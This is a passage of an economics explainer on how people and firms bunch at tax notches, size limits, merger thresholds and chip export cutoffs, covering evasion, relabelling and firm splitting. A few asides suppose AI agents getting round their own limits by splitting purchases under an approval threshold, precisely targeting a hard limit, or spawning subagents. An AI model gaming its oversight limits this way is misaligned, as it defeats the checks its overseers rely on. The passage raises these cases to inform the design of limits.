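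For anyone who picked the cheaper option, this replaced each notch with two kinks, one at the cutoff, where the rate on further income rose, and one at a higher income, where it fell. The government also raised the cutoffs. The notches at 500,000, 600,000, 700,000 and 850,000 rupees disappeared, and new kinks appeared at 550,000, 650,000, 750,000 and 900,000.

In the 2008 returns, the bunching at the old notches was gone. The possible exception was a very small pile at 500,000, which Kleven and Waseem attribute to another rule, since many wage earners below that income didn't have to file a return. At the new kinks they found little or no bunching, and where the rate fell they found no gap. (Their introduction calls the bunching at the new kinks statistically insignificant. A later sentence says that it is "never statistically insignificant", which looks like a slip.)

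The first result is more convincing. If habit or standard pay scales had caused the earlier bunching, it should have lasted more than a few months after the notches ended.

The lack of bunching at the new kinks is harder to interpret, because theory predicts a smaller pile there anyway. Suppose the elasticity is 0.02, close to the average for wage earners in the table, and the rate on further income rises from 5% to 40% at 650,000 rupees. Saez's formula then gives a reach of about 6,000 rupees, compared with 11,300 to 26,900 for the old notches. Since only about one wage earner in ten responded even to the notches, a pile at the kink would be hard to see.

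The 2008 returns also cover only the first year of the kinks, whereas the notches had been in place since 2004. The bunching that Saez found in the United States took years to grow.

The new system was also hard to understand. About 20% of the people who should have chosen the alternative calculation used the notched schedule and overstated their tax. The limited bunching at the new kinks was just below them rather than on both sides, as if some taxpayers still thought they were notches. With this reform, we are therefore comparing notches that people had known for several years with kinks that many of them misunderstood.

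The published article seems to have dropped this comparison. Kleven and Waseem don't mention the reform in their 2013 abstract. In a thesis chapter from the same year with the article's title, Waseem says in a footnote that an earlier version analysed the reform in detail. He doesn't explain the omission or withdraw the result, and he writes that the reform had confirmed their method. The finding is still the best direct evidence on the difference between notches and kinks, but it comes from one year of data in a working paper.

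### Notches in the laboratory and in Dutch benefits

A laboratory experiment can remove many of the complications of a real tax system. In *Tax Notches in the Lab*, Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues (2025) had participants earn income through effort and then report it for tax. They compared a flat tax with a notched one, each with and without the chance to under-report. Under the notched tax, participants at or below a threshold paid a lower rate, while those above it paid the standard rate on all their income.

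Participants bunched strongly at the notch whether or not they could cheat. So notches can cause bunching even without tax evasion or the employers and pay scales that shape incomes outside the laboratory. But the experiment didn't include a kinked tax, so it can't show whether people respond less to kinks than to notches.

Bernasconi and colleagues also cite field studies from several countries that found large responses to notches in different taxes. But a notch doesn't guarantee bunching. *Non-Bunching at Kinks and Notches in Cash Transfers* (Bosch, Jongen and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in the Netherlands did not bunch at kinks or notches in the benefit system.

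This is a problem for the simple theory, in which losing a 1,000-euro benefit by earning one euro too much is the same to a taxpayer as paying a new 1,000-euro tax. If Dutch recipients had known about the notches and could easily have adjusted their incomes, at least some should have moved below them, even with an elasticity of zero. The Dutch result suggests that the size of the jump matters little if people don't notice it or can't act on it.

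### What a missing bump at a kink means

The incomes wage earners end up with roughly fit a pattern of gentle responses to kinks and sharp responses to notches, but this pattern can mislead in a few ways.

Most of the response to a kink leaves no bump, so a smooth distribution doesn't prove that people ignored the higher rate. That response has to be detected in other ways, for example by comparing people whose tax rates changed with people whose rates didn't. Chetty and colleagues did this for several small Danish reforms, which raised or lowered what people kept of any extra income by up to 10%. Over two years, the estimated elasticity was almost exactly zero, and the data ruled out anything much above 0.004. At least in Denmark, people who didn't bunch at small kinks didn't respond measurably to small tax changes either. Chetty and colleagues think the long-run response is much larger,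 because changing jobs is hard and employers set the hours.

The lack of bunching also doesn't show that people would ignore a kink if doing so lost them a lot of money. Chetty and colleagues estimate that even a Danish worker with an elasticity of 0.5 would lose only about 2% of her consumption by ignoring the top kink. With a lower elasticity, she would lose less. But at Pakistan's larger notches, someone who went slightly over lost 2.5% of his income, whatever his elasticity. So part of the difference in behavior between kinks and notches in these data comes from how much people lose by ignoring them.

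The Pakistani companies also show that a large pile can form at a kink when people have a strong reason to stop there and an easy way to do so. Replacing a notch with a kink could therefore still leave a pile at the cutoff if people are good at controlling the measured number.

All the kinks in these studies had corners. None of the studies tested a penalty whose rate climbs steadily, so they provide no evidence about the prediction that nobody bunches under such a penalty.

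## What do firms do at size limits and product cutoffs?

Firms stop just short of cutoffs in headcount, merger value and chip performance, and carmakers tune their cars to land just on the favorable side of fuel-economy cutoffs. Nvidia built one chip for China with a performance score of 4,750 when the limit was 4,800. But American companies that buy publicly traded rivals don't bunch below the merger-reporting threshold, and there is no evidence so far that AI developers bunch below legal limits on training.

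### French firms at 50 employees

From 1995 to 2007, the years Garicano and colleagues studied, French law imposed many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Besides the works council, a firm of that size had to form a health and safety committee, accept a union representative if its workers wanted one, share profits with staff, report its employment contracts to the authorities every month and formally assess each worker over 45. It also faced greater liability for accidents and much higher costs if it dismissed ten or more people at once.

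Except for the works council's minimum budget, the costs of these requirements are hard to measure, so Garicano and colleagues inferred them from what firms did to avoid the requirements. They had tax records for about 2.2 million firms a year and focused on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing.

The surplus of firms started at about 46 employees and peaked at 49, and the shortage ran from 50 to almost 60. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to have exactly the same number the next year (12%) than firms with 47 (4%) or 52 (2%). Firms just below 50 employees were unusually productive for their size, which makes sense if some of them would have grown without the rules.

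The model behind the estimate comes from the economist Robert Lucas. People differ in managerial talent, and better managers run larger firms. Each extra worker adds less than the one before, because the manager's attention is spread more thinly, so a firm hires until the next worker adds only as much as she costs. Its profit is

αn^θ − wn, with up to 49 workers

αn^θ − τwn − F, with more than 49

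Here α is the manager's talent, n is the number of workers and w is the wage. The higher the exponent θ, the more slowly the returns to hiring diminish, and θ is set to 0.8 in the main estimates. The rules enter the model as a fixed charge F and a tax on the wages of all workers, including the first 49, where τ is 1 plus the tax rate.

A tax on each worker would make the largest firms smaller, whereas a fixed charge alone would not. The tax would therefore lower the whole line on the graph beyond the gap, and the French line is lower there. From the size of the drop, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

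To their surprise, the fixed charge came out negative, at about 0.94 of one worker's annual wage. They suggest that the information firms have to collect for the authorities may also help them run their business. Adding the two parts gives the cost of crossing the line:

50 × 0.023 − 0.94 = 0.21

The fiftieth employee therefore costs a firm her wage plus about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, which is some €6,700 at the average wage in the data. This notch is small, but by the same formula the rules cost a firm with 500 employees about ten and a half workers' annual pay, so the burden is largest for firms far above the cutoff.

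The 2.3% tax estimate depends heavily on θ. If returns to hiring diminish very slowly (θ of 0.9), even a small tax makes firms much smaller, so a tax of 0.7% would explain the data. With θ at 0.5, the tax would have to be 5.9%. The estimate also varies by industry: *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017), a plain-language account, puts it at 3.5% in transport and 0.8% in business services.

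Askenazy and colleagues found that the spike disappears in payroll records. This casts more doubt on the spike than on the 2.3% estimate, which depends mainly on the lower line beyond 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues also got similar results when they used payroll data.

### What the spike leaves out

The number of firms with 49 employees is a poor measure of what the rules cost the economy. A firm that would have had 51 employees and one that would have had 60 each add one firm to the spike, but the first gives up 2 jobs and the second gives up 11. Large firms that follow the rules and hire fewer people because of them don't add to the spike.

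The total also depends on wages, which can't be inferred from the spike. When larger firms want fewer workers, wages should fall across the economy. If wages can fall freely, the model predicts a drop of 1.8%. That offsets most of the 2.3% tax, so large firms' labour costs rise by only 0.5% and they shrink by 2.5%. Small firms, which pay the lower wage but not the tax, grow by 9%, and the number of jobs hardly changes.

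In this case, the loss is 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of it is the direct cost of compliance, such as managers' time and lawyers' fees. The loss from having too many people work for less able managers is only 0.02% of GDP.

In France, the minimum wage and union agreements stop wages from falling that far. Garicano and colleagues' main estimate assumes that wages make only 70% of the adjustment. Under that assumption, large firms shrink by 5%, about 140,000 jobs disappear and the loss rises to 3.4% of GDP. This is more than twice the loss in the other estimate, although both use the same firms and the same spike.

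These figures include the costs of the rules but not all their possible benefits. Pay doesn't drop in firms just above the cutoff, which suggests that workers don't value the extra protections enough to accept less money for them. But a safety committee could save the public money on health care. Garicano and colleagues say their results don't show that the rules are excessive.

A size limit can also slow firms' growth without producing much of a spike in the number of firms just below it. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of several other countries, including Italy and Portugal, in which firms just below a cutoff grew more slowly but the overall distribution of firm sizes hardly changed. They suggest that overlapping rules, patchy enforcement or errors in the employment data could have blurred any spike.

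### Cars tuned to the line

A carmaker can respond to a cutoff by changing a product without changing the size of the company. Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more is exempt, but the manufacturer pays $1,000 for each car rated slightly lower. The tax rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars, so near a step, an extra tenth of a mile per gallon can save hundreds of dollars on every car of that model.

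The fuel-economy labels that American dealers must display create another set of notches. They show whole numbers, so a rating of 24.4 appears as 24 and a rating of 24.5 as 25. No tax changes at that point, but the car looks better to buyers.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under both the tax and the labels. Here the ratings bunch just above the cutoff, because higher ratings get better treatment.

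Small changes to a car's tyres, weight or gearing can add a few tenths of a mile per gallon. Such a change lowers the tax only if it moves the car past a cutoff. Improving a car from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg saves the manufacturer $1,000, but improving it from 22.5 to 26 saves nothing.

### Mergers below the reporting threshold

Mergers are the closest of these cases to acquiring power, because a company that buys another gains staff, technology and customers, and may remove a rival. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait up to 30 days, or longer if the agencies ask for more information. The size threshold is a notch because crossing it brings paperwork, delay and a chance that the agencies will intervene, even though a merger's size doesn't affect whether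 it is legal.

The agencies may also challenge smaller mergers if they find out about them. In 2020, companies reported 1,637 mergers and the agencies investigated 169, according to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024).

In 2001, the threshold for reporting mergers rose from about $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to study what companies do when they no longer have to report. He compared newly exempt deals with deals large enough to need a report both before and after the change. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers.

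Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, but not among the larger ones. A general merger boom would have increased mergers in both groups. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to the weaker scrutiny.

The extra mergers could be anywhere below the new line, so this is not bunching in the strict sense. It shows that a reporting rule can deter behaviour over a wide range, and that the behaviour increases when the cutoff moves. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over the next ten years.

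That study left out most mergers because the companies hadn't published a price. In a 2023 follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that nearly 60% of some 123,000 deals between 1994 and 2011 had no public price. After 2001, the number of such deals grew by almost 50% relative to the others. Companies may have learned to withhold prices, since an exempt merger can still attract the agencies' attention if its terms are in the news.

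Wollmann worked out some of the undisclosed prices from annual accounts. If a company spent $60 million on acquisitions in a year and one of its two deals cost $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the undisclosed prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have needed a report under the old rules but not the new ones. He estimates that exempt mergers between competitors affected $658 billion of output by the end of 2011, with deals at undisclosed prices accounting for $385 billion of that.

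### Who bunches just below the merger threshold

John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart looked for bunching at the threshold itself in US deals from 2001 to 2019, as they describe in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). Their journal article of the same name reports about 40% more deals just below the threshold than they would expect without it.

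Three checks support their reading. The threshold now rises most years, and the pile of deals just below it moves with it. Deals don't pile up below the following year's threshold, which companies have no reason to stay below yet. Hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt whatever their size, don't pile up either.

The deals in the pile were more likely to involve private companies, which have no stock market price, and buyers paid less than usual. In return, buyers were more likely to keep the target's chief executive on, extend its directors' insurance and pay entirely in cash. Many contracts included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the acquired business does. Since nobody knows in advance how much an earnout will pay, the buyer has some freedom in valuing the deal when it closes.

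A master's thesis summarised by Financial Forum also found bunching in a sample of nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023. All-cash deals were more than twice as likely as others to fall just below the threshold.

The bunching disappears when both the buyer and the target are publicly traded, according to Aggarwal and Baxamusa's study of deals from 1998 to 2019. A listed company's market value is public, and its shareholders have to approve the sale, so a buyer can't easily swap part of the price for a job or a board seat. Buyers could still have chosen smaller targets or abandoned deals above the line, and either response could have caused bunching. Since there was none, companies seem to have bunched mainly where they could adjust the stated price.

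Even so, the reporting rule mattered for listed companies. After mergers just below the threshold, the combined firms cut research, patenting and investment more than firms whose mergers were just above it.

### Did the unreported mergers do harm?

Wollmann's first study couldn't show that the extra mergers hurt anyone, as Stapp (2019) argues in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. The industry categories in the data are often far broader than real markets, so two companies in the same category may not compete at all. Companies may also have merged more simply because merging had become cheaper and less uncertain. The agencies rarely blocked mergers in either period, averaging 13 a year before the change and 9 afterwards.

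In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann followed about 4,000 changes of ownership at US dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. About half were large enough that the companies had to report them. The FTC forced companies to sell clinics in close to 90% of the reported acquisitions that would have left a local market highly concentrated. It almost never did so when such acquisitions went unreported, even if they created a local monopoly.

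After unreported acquisitions that sharply reduced competition, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that reporting every merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. His estimate excludes the companies' own costs.

A dialysis clinic might be worth only $3–5 million, so a chain could buy a dozen rivals without reporting any of them. This matters for limits on AI agents too, although applying it to AI is an inference. If an agent needs approval only for single purchases of computing above some amount, it could gain a lot of power through many purchases far below that amount. Those purchases would not bunch just under the cutoff, so looking for bunching would not reveal them.

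The threshold is now about $134 million. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* reports that technology deals have gradually moved closer to it. Among major deals below the threshold between 2013 and 2024, one reached 99.5% of it. This shows how precisely a company can target the threshold, though a selection of prominent deals can't establish how common the practice is.

A company may also be able to avoid filing a report on a large deal. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, licensed the technology of another chip maker, Groq, and agreed to hire its key employees. The companies did not file a report, apparently because this was not a purchase of shares or assets. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes a March 2026 letter to Nvidia in which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the company may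 have broken the law by structuring the deal to avoid review.

### Chips built for export rules

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Companies need a licence to sell China chips above the rule's threshold, and for years the department's default was generally to refuse. This makes the rule much closer to a hard limit than a tax notch is.

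The main measure is a processing score, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was set at 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

At first, the limit covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced this speed to 400 in its A100 chip, kept the processing power and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023, officials dropped the speed condition, so the limit covered any chip with a high enough score. They also added lower limits for data-centre chips, based partly on processing power per unit of chip area.

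The new rules covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that can also run AI models. Nvidia responded with a slightly weaker version for China, the RTX 4090D, and later did the same with the next generation. For data centres, it designed the H20 to fit under the lower limits.

| Chip | Approximate score | Limit | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,286 | 4,800 | 10% above |
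| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% below |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% below |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% below |

The RTX 4090D has an unusually clear counterfactual because Nvidia kept selling the original RTX 4090 in other countries. The difference between the two cards directly measures what Nvidia gave up to stay under the limit. The usual bunching methods don't apply here, because a few products from one company can't form a distribution.

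Nvidia left a margin of only 1–2% below the limit. A chip maker can calculate the score from the design, so it has little reason to leave a wider one. The limit applies to each chip, not to the number a customer buys. By this score, nine RTX 4090Ds have as much processing power as eight RTX 4090s.

Officials changed the cutoff again in April 2025, when they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well. This time they considered how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory and other chips, which the processing score doesn't measure. That summer, the government agreed to allow H20 exports after all.

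In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened the rules further. Companies still needed a licence for chips above the old limits, but the department would consider applications case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. This made Nvidia's H200 eligible for review, though it scores about 15,800, more than three times the old limit. The rules have changed so often that these may not have lasted through 2026.

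Each time Nvidia designed a chip to fit the rule, officials had to decide whether the rule still measured what they cared about. In 2023 and early 2025, they decided it didn't. A developer who sets a hard limit on an AI agent might have to revise it in the same way if the agent, like Nvidia, works out exactly where the limit is and what it leaves out.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws now set cutoffs for AI models based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

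These are notches, so theory predicts that some developers will stop just below them. There is no published evidence that they do.

If AI developers were bunching just below compute thresholds, it would be hard to detect. Few models are near the thresholds, and many developers don't publish their training compute. Outsiders' estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to distinguish a model at 90% of the threshold from one at 110%.

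There is also reason to expect little bunching among the leading developers. The largest training runs have grown several-fold a year, so a company that stopped at 10^25 FLOP to avoid safety paperwork would soon fall far behind its competitors. Bunching is more likely among smaller developers whose plans would take them just past a threshold, because they have more reason to stop there.

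## Is the behaviour changed, or only the number that is measured?

Suppose a tax applies to any shop with annual sales above 500,000, and a shop is on course for 520,000. Its owner could close for two weeks in December. She could leave 20,000 of cash sales off her tax return, or enter them under a heading that the tax doesn't count. She could move the café at the back into a separate company, so that neither business has sales above 500,000. Or she could put January dates on December's last invoices.

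Each of these gets her under the cutoff, but only closing the shop reduces what she sells. A researcher who sees many shops just under 500,000 can't tell from that clustering alone what their owners did. Leaving sales out (underreporting) and entering them under another heading (reclassifying) are both forms of relabelling, but they leave different traces in the records. Splitting a business and shifting sales between years also leave distinct traces.

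### Two piles that look the same

In their laboratory experiment on tax notches, Bernasconi and colleagues could see how much people really earned, which tax returns don't show. Their 510 participants, students in Venice, earned a euro for each slider they moved to the right place on a screen, with two minutes per round. Under the notched tax, they paid 10% if they earned up to 10 euros and 40% of everything if they earned more. Those who could under-report faced a one-in-ten chance of an audit and a fine of twice the unpaid tax.

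Participants who couldn't cheat earned exactly 10 euros in about 24% of rounds. Those who could cheat also reported exactly 10 euros in about 24% of rounds, but they earned that amount in only about 10%. An official who had only the tax returns would have seen the same bunching in both groups.

Bernasconi and colleagues attribute 43% of the bunching in reported income at 10 euros to people who stopped working at that amount, and 57% to people who changed only what they reported. These shares exclude people who report 10 euros even under a flat tax.

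Surprisingly, these false reports coincided with less evasion. Participants hid an average of 39% of their income under the notched tax and 49% under the flat one. Most of the false reports came from people who earned more than 10 euros and would probably have reported less than 10 under the flat 40% tax. At a rate of 10%, hiding the last few euros saved them very little, so they reported income right up to the cutoff. But the notched tax was never higher than the flat tax and was much lower below the cutoff, so the experiment doesn't suggest that adding a penalty above a cutoff would make people more honest.

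Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to rely on indirect signs of evasion. Bernasconi and colleagues list several from other studies, such as self-employed people responding more than employees, or a company's reported sales changing when its spending on supplies doesn't. These signs can be misleading. For example, self-employed people can more easily hide income, but they can also more easily change their hours.

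### A kink that barely affects production

One way to tell misreporting from changed behaviour is to find a cutoff that gives people a strong reason to misreport and almost no reason to change what they do. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, found one in Pakistan's company tax. Companies paid 35% of profits or 0.5% of turnover, whichever was more, and they bunched at profits of 1.43% of turnover.

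Suppose a company could make one more sale for 100 rupees. Under the profit tax, it keeps 65% of the profit from the sale, so the sale is worth making whenever it brings in more than it costs, just as it would be without any tax. Under the turnover tax, the company pays half a rupee on the sale, so it gives up only sales that would have earned it less than that.

Inventing 100 rupees of costs, on the other hand, saves the company 35 rupees under the profit tax and nothing under the turnover tax.

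Best and colleagues put the two responses into one formula:

change in reported profit rate ≈ (0.005² / 0.35) × e + fall in overstated costs as a share of turnover

Here e is the elasticity of the company's output, and its coefficient is only about 0.00007. The bunching implies that the marginal buncher's reported profit rate was about 0.96 percentage points higher than it would have been under a profit tax alone. If changes in production explained all of that difference, e would have to be 134, far above any realistic value.

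Nearly all of the change must therefore come from the second term, which is 0.96 divided by 1.43, or about 67%, of profits at the kink. The exact value of e hardly matters, since even an elasticity of 5 would lower the estimate only to about 64%. Best and colleagues conclude that taxing turnover instead of profits reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

That is the highest estimate, and it is fairly sensitive to how the researchers draw the counterfactual distribution. Estimates for other groups and years go down to about 15%. The evidence that evasion is the main cause is stronger than the evidence for any single figure. For example, some new, small companies bunched less than half as much as companies that paid the usual 35% profit tax. They faced the same turnover tax but paid only 20% on profits, so each invented cost saved them less.

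Best and colleagues also checked whether companies taxed on turnover reported too much profit because they had little reason to list all their costs. The tax return had 42 separate lines for costs, and there was no sign that companies filled in fewer of them when the turnover tax applied.

### Two records of the same income

Unlike Pakistan's company tax, most cutoffs give people reasons both to do less and to report less. Researchers can still tell the two apart if someone else has recorded the same quantity, as with the French payroll records, which did not show the spike at 49 employees.

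Bergolo, Burdin and colleagues (2021), in *Digging into the Channels of Bunching*, combined tax returns with employers' reports for more than 1.6 million workers in Uruguay from 2010 to 2016. They looked at the kink where income tax starts and the rate rises from 0 to 10%. Taxable income bunched there a little, which implies an elasticity of about 0.06. Gross earnings (earnings before deductions) didn't bunch at all.

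So most of these people were not limiting their earnings to stop at the line. Near the kink, workers made more use of deductions they had to claim themselves, and people who claimed such deductions bunched more than people who didn't. This may be legal. Someone who remembers to claim a legitimate deduction lowers her taxable income without working less or lying.

Other workers do seem to have underreported their income. Among those who claimed no such deductions, the gap between the income they declared and the income their employer declared for them jumps at the kink. The tax office held both figures, so a second record may not deter people much if nobody acts on the difference. Bergolo and colleagues found no evidence that employers helped their workers hide income.

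### Office costs that became research

In China, companies that spend enough on research and development (R&D) can qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of the usual 25%. Since 2008, the minimum has been 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. As with fuel economy in cars, the better treatment is above the notch.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that firms in each size group bunched at their own group's threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before 2008 and started to bunch only after losing them.

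Chinese accounting rules made it possible to test whether this research was real. Firms record R&D under administrative expenses, along with items such as managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. If a firm reclassifies some of these other expenses as research, their reported total falls by the amount reclassified, whereas it has no obvious reason to change if the firm just spends more on research.

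They did fall abruptly at each group's threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. Some of the drop could be innocent, since a firm might really have moved money from administration to research, or started to count research it had previously overlooked.

Chen and colleagues then built a model in which a firm can reach the threshold by doing more research, relabelling, or both. Their estimates imply that 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported was relabelled. The share ranged from about 4% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42% for one at the ninetieth. Firms with few good research projects relabelled the most.

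The share of the *extra* spending that was relabelled is less certain. A 2018 working paper version of the study, by Chen, Liu and colleagues and with the same title, put it at 30%. The published estimates suggest a higher share. The median participant raised its real research spending by 16.4%, so a firm that would have spent 100 without the programme would spend about 116 with it. If that is 75.8% of what the firm reports, it reports about 154, and 38 of the 54 extra units, or roughly 70%, are relabelled expenses. Combining a median with an average is crude, but the gap between 30% and 70% is large enough that neither figure is very reliable.

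In the model, overstating research slightly costs a firm little, but the cost rises steeply as the overstatement grows. Most firms therefore combine some real research with some relabelling. Relabelling also draws in firms further below the threshold, for which closing the whole gap with real research wouldn't be worthwhile, so a pile at a threshold can be large partly because the measured number is easy to change.

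The Chinese data can also be used to test whether firms moved sales between years. Since the threshold is a share of sales, a firm could reach it by delaying some sales until the next year or leaving them out. If firms did this, average sales would drop suddenly at the threshold, but they don't. Nor did firms inflate their sales to enter a larger size group with a lower requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the tax office also has invoices from a firm's business partners, and because managers don't like to report low sales when others judge them by that number. The programme also used three years of accounts, which probably made it less useful to move sales from one year to the next. Shifting could be much more common under a rule based on a single year and a number that nobody else records.

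### One company becomes two

A firm can also stay below a size limit, without shrinking or misstating anything, by splitting into several firms. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, found that large Japanese companies did this to "masquerade" as small ones. The details below come from a draft, Onji (2006).

Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. A firm normally paid 3% of its sales, minus the tax it had already paid on its purchases. But firms with sales of up to 500 million yen, about $3.3 million, could use a simpler method, treating purchases as 80% of sales and paying 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of sales.

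The assumption was generous to many firms. A firm whose purchases were actually only 65% of its sales would normally owe 1.05% of sales in tax. With sales of 500 million yen, it saved about 2.3 million yen a year (roughly $15,000) by using the simple method. If its sales rose above 500 million yen, it lost the whole saving. A firm with sales of a billion yen could get the saving twice by splitting in half.

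One trucking group, S-Line, founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was going through parliament. The new company had the same address, telephone number and official representative as an existing one. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, just too much for a single company to qualify.

Onji measured how common this was using data on listed companies and their subsidiaries. Between 1988 and 1990, the share of companies with sales of around 500 million yen rose by about 12%, while the share with sales between roughly 570 million and 990 million yen fell. Companies in that higher range could get under the 500 million yen threshold by splitting in two. Onji found no similar change between 1998 and 2000, when there was no longer a threshold at 500 million yen. He estimates that the tax influenced 11–13% of the new companies that these groups founded between July 1988 and March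 1991.

The splits had little effect on what the groups did, since the same trucks presumably made the same deliveries. They cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, only 3.4% of what it lost by favouring small businesses. But Onji's data cover corporate groups, which can split much more easily than an independent shop.

Lawmakers can respond by counting connected firms as one. Japan's law did so from the start, but only if the parent had set up the new company by giving it assets instead of cash, and if related parties closely held its shares. A parent could avoid the rule by contributing cash, which was the more common method. Even a company covered by the rule counted separately in later years if it was in a different industry category from its parent. No such rule covered unincorporated businesses.

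An aggregation rule therefore needs its own definition of "connected", and firms can arrange their affairs around that too. A definition based on who controls a company would be harder to avoid than one based on how its founders paid for it, but officials would find it harder to check. (A limit on an AI agent's copies raises the same question about any subagents it starts.)

Japan also made splitting less rewarding. In 1991 it lowered the threshold to 400 million yen and brought the assumed purchases closer to each industry's real ones. Further cuts brought the threshold to 50 million yen by 2004.

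### How cheaply can the number move?

A cutoff directly restricts only the number that officials measure. The harder it is to change that number without changing the underlying activity, the more the cutoff restricts the activity too.

In Japan, the registration tax on a new company started at 150,000 yen, a small fraction of what a large firm could save in a year by splitting. Splitting had other costs, such as running two sets of accounts, but many groups evidently found them bearable. Chinese firms could relabel office costs as research in their own books. They didn't alter their sales figures, probably because others were tracking them too.

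A crude measure can therefore be better if it is hard to fake. Turnover is a poor guide to what a company can afford to pay, and taxing it discourages some worthwhile production. But in a simulation by Best and colleagues, replacing Pakistan's profit tax with a low turnover tax raised revenue by 74% without reducing companies' total after-tax profits, because companies evaded much less tax.

Removing the cutoff changes who has a reason to misreport and how strong that reason is, but doesn't eliminate it. The next table uses the invented income taxes from earlier to show how much tax a person saves by hiding 100 of her income.

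| True income | Flat 20% tax | Kink at 50,000 | Notch at 50,000 | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,100 | 20 | 40 | 2,020 | 40 |
| 60,000 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Under the notch, someone just over the line has a strong incentive to hide a small amount of income. Someone who earns 100,000 would have to hide half her income to avoid the charge, so the notch gives her little extra reason to lie. Under the smooth penalty, nobody gains much by hiding a small amount, but everyone gains something from each further amount they hide, and people with the highest incomes gain the most. Reported incomes don't bunch at any point, so investigators would need audits or a second record to detect the lying.

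Chen and colleagues compared the notch with a simulated tax credit that pays firms 20% of any additional research spending, with no threshold. If no firm relabels, the credit is far cheaper. Their measure of the tax revenue given up for extra real research is 0.15 for the credit and 2.5 for the notch. But if firms relabel 24% of what they report under the credit as well, its figure rises to 4.13, because the government then pays for relabelled expenses at every firm while real research barely grows. The two policies cost the same when firms relabel about 14% under the credit.

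Chen and colleagues expect more relabelling under a credit because officials would have to watch every firm that does research, not only those that apply for the lower tax rate. That is plausible, but the researchers assumed it and had no data on Chinese firms under such a credit. If officials could check every firm's research spending cheaply, the credit would be the better policy.

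## Why do many people not bunch, and would a better optimizer?

According to Kleven and Waseem, about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed in Pakistan's dominated regions stayed there, even though they could have had more money by earning less. Some misread the tax schedule, and others probably couldn't change their hours or pay. People who know the rules better tend to hit cutoffs more often and more precisely, so a better optimizer should usually bunch more. At kinks, though, some people bunch only because they mistake the kink for a notch, and they would stop if they understood the rules.

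### How much bunching do frictions hide?

The unresponsive share comes from a comparison of head counts. Suppose a dominated region would have held 1,000 people without the notch, and the tax office finds 900 there. Without frictions it would find nobody, so the unresponsive share is 90%. Kleven and Waseem call this share a* and use it to scale up the pile below the notch:

bunching without frictions = observed bunching / (1 − a*)

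Without frictions, bunching would be ten times as large if a* is 0.9, and two to five times as large if a* is between 0.5 and 0.8, as it is for the self-employed.

Some people in a dominated region may not be making a mistake. They might accept less money this year because higher pay now leads to higher pay later. That could make sense near the top of the region, where they lose almost nothing today, but it makes little sense just above the notch, where they lose a lump sum for a trivial rise in earnings. Waseem therefore repeated the count using only the lower half of each region, and the unresponsive shares hardly changed.

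The formula also assumes that the unresponsive share is the same all the way up to the marginal buncher, which is less plausible. The next table shows why, using the earlier tax example, where the rate rises from 20% to 30% at 100 and the elasticity is 0.25. It gives how much take-home pay, after allowing for effort, a person loses if she ignores the cutoff and earns what she would have under the flat 20% tax.

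| Income if she ignores the cutoff | Loss at the kink | Loss at the notch |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.14 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 0.18 | 9.7 |
| 120 | 0.19 | 7.5 |
| 130 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| 139 | 0.22 | 0.7 |

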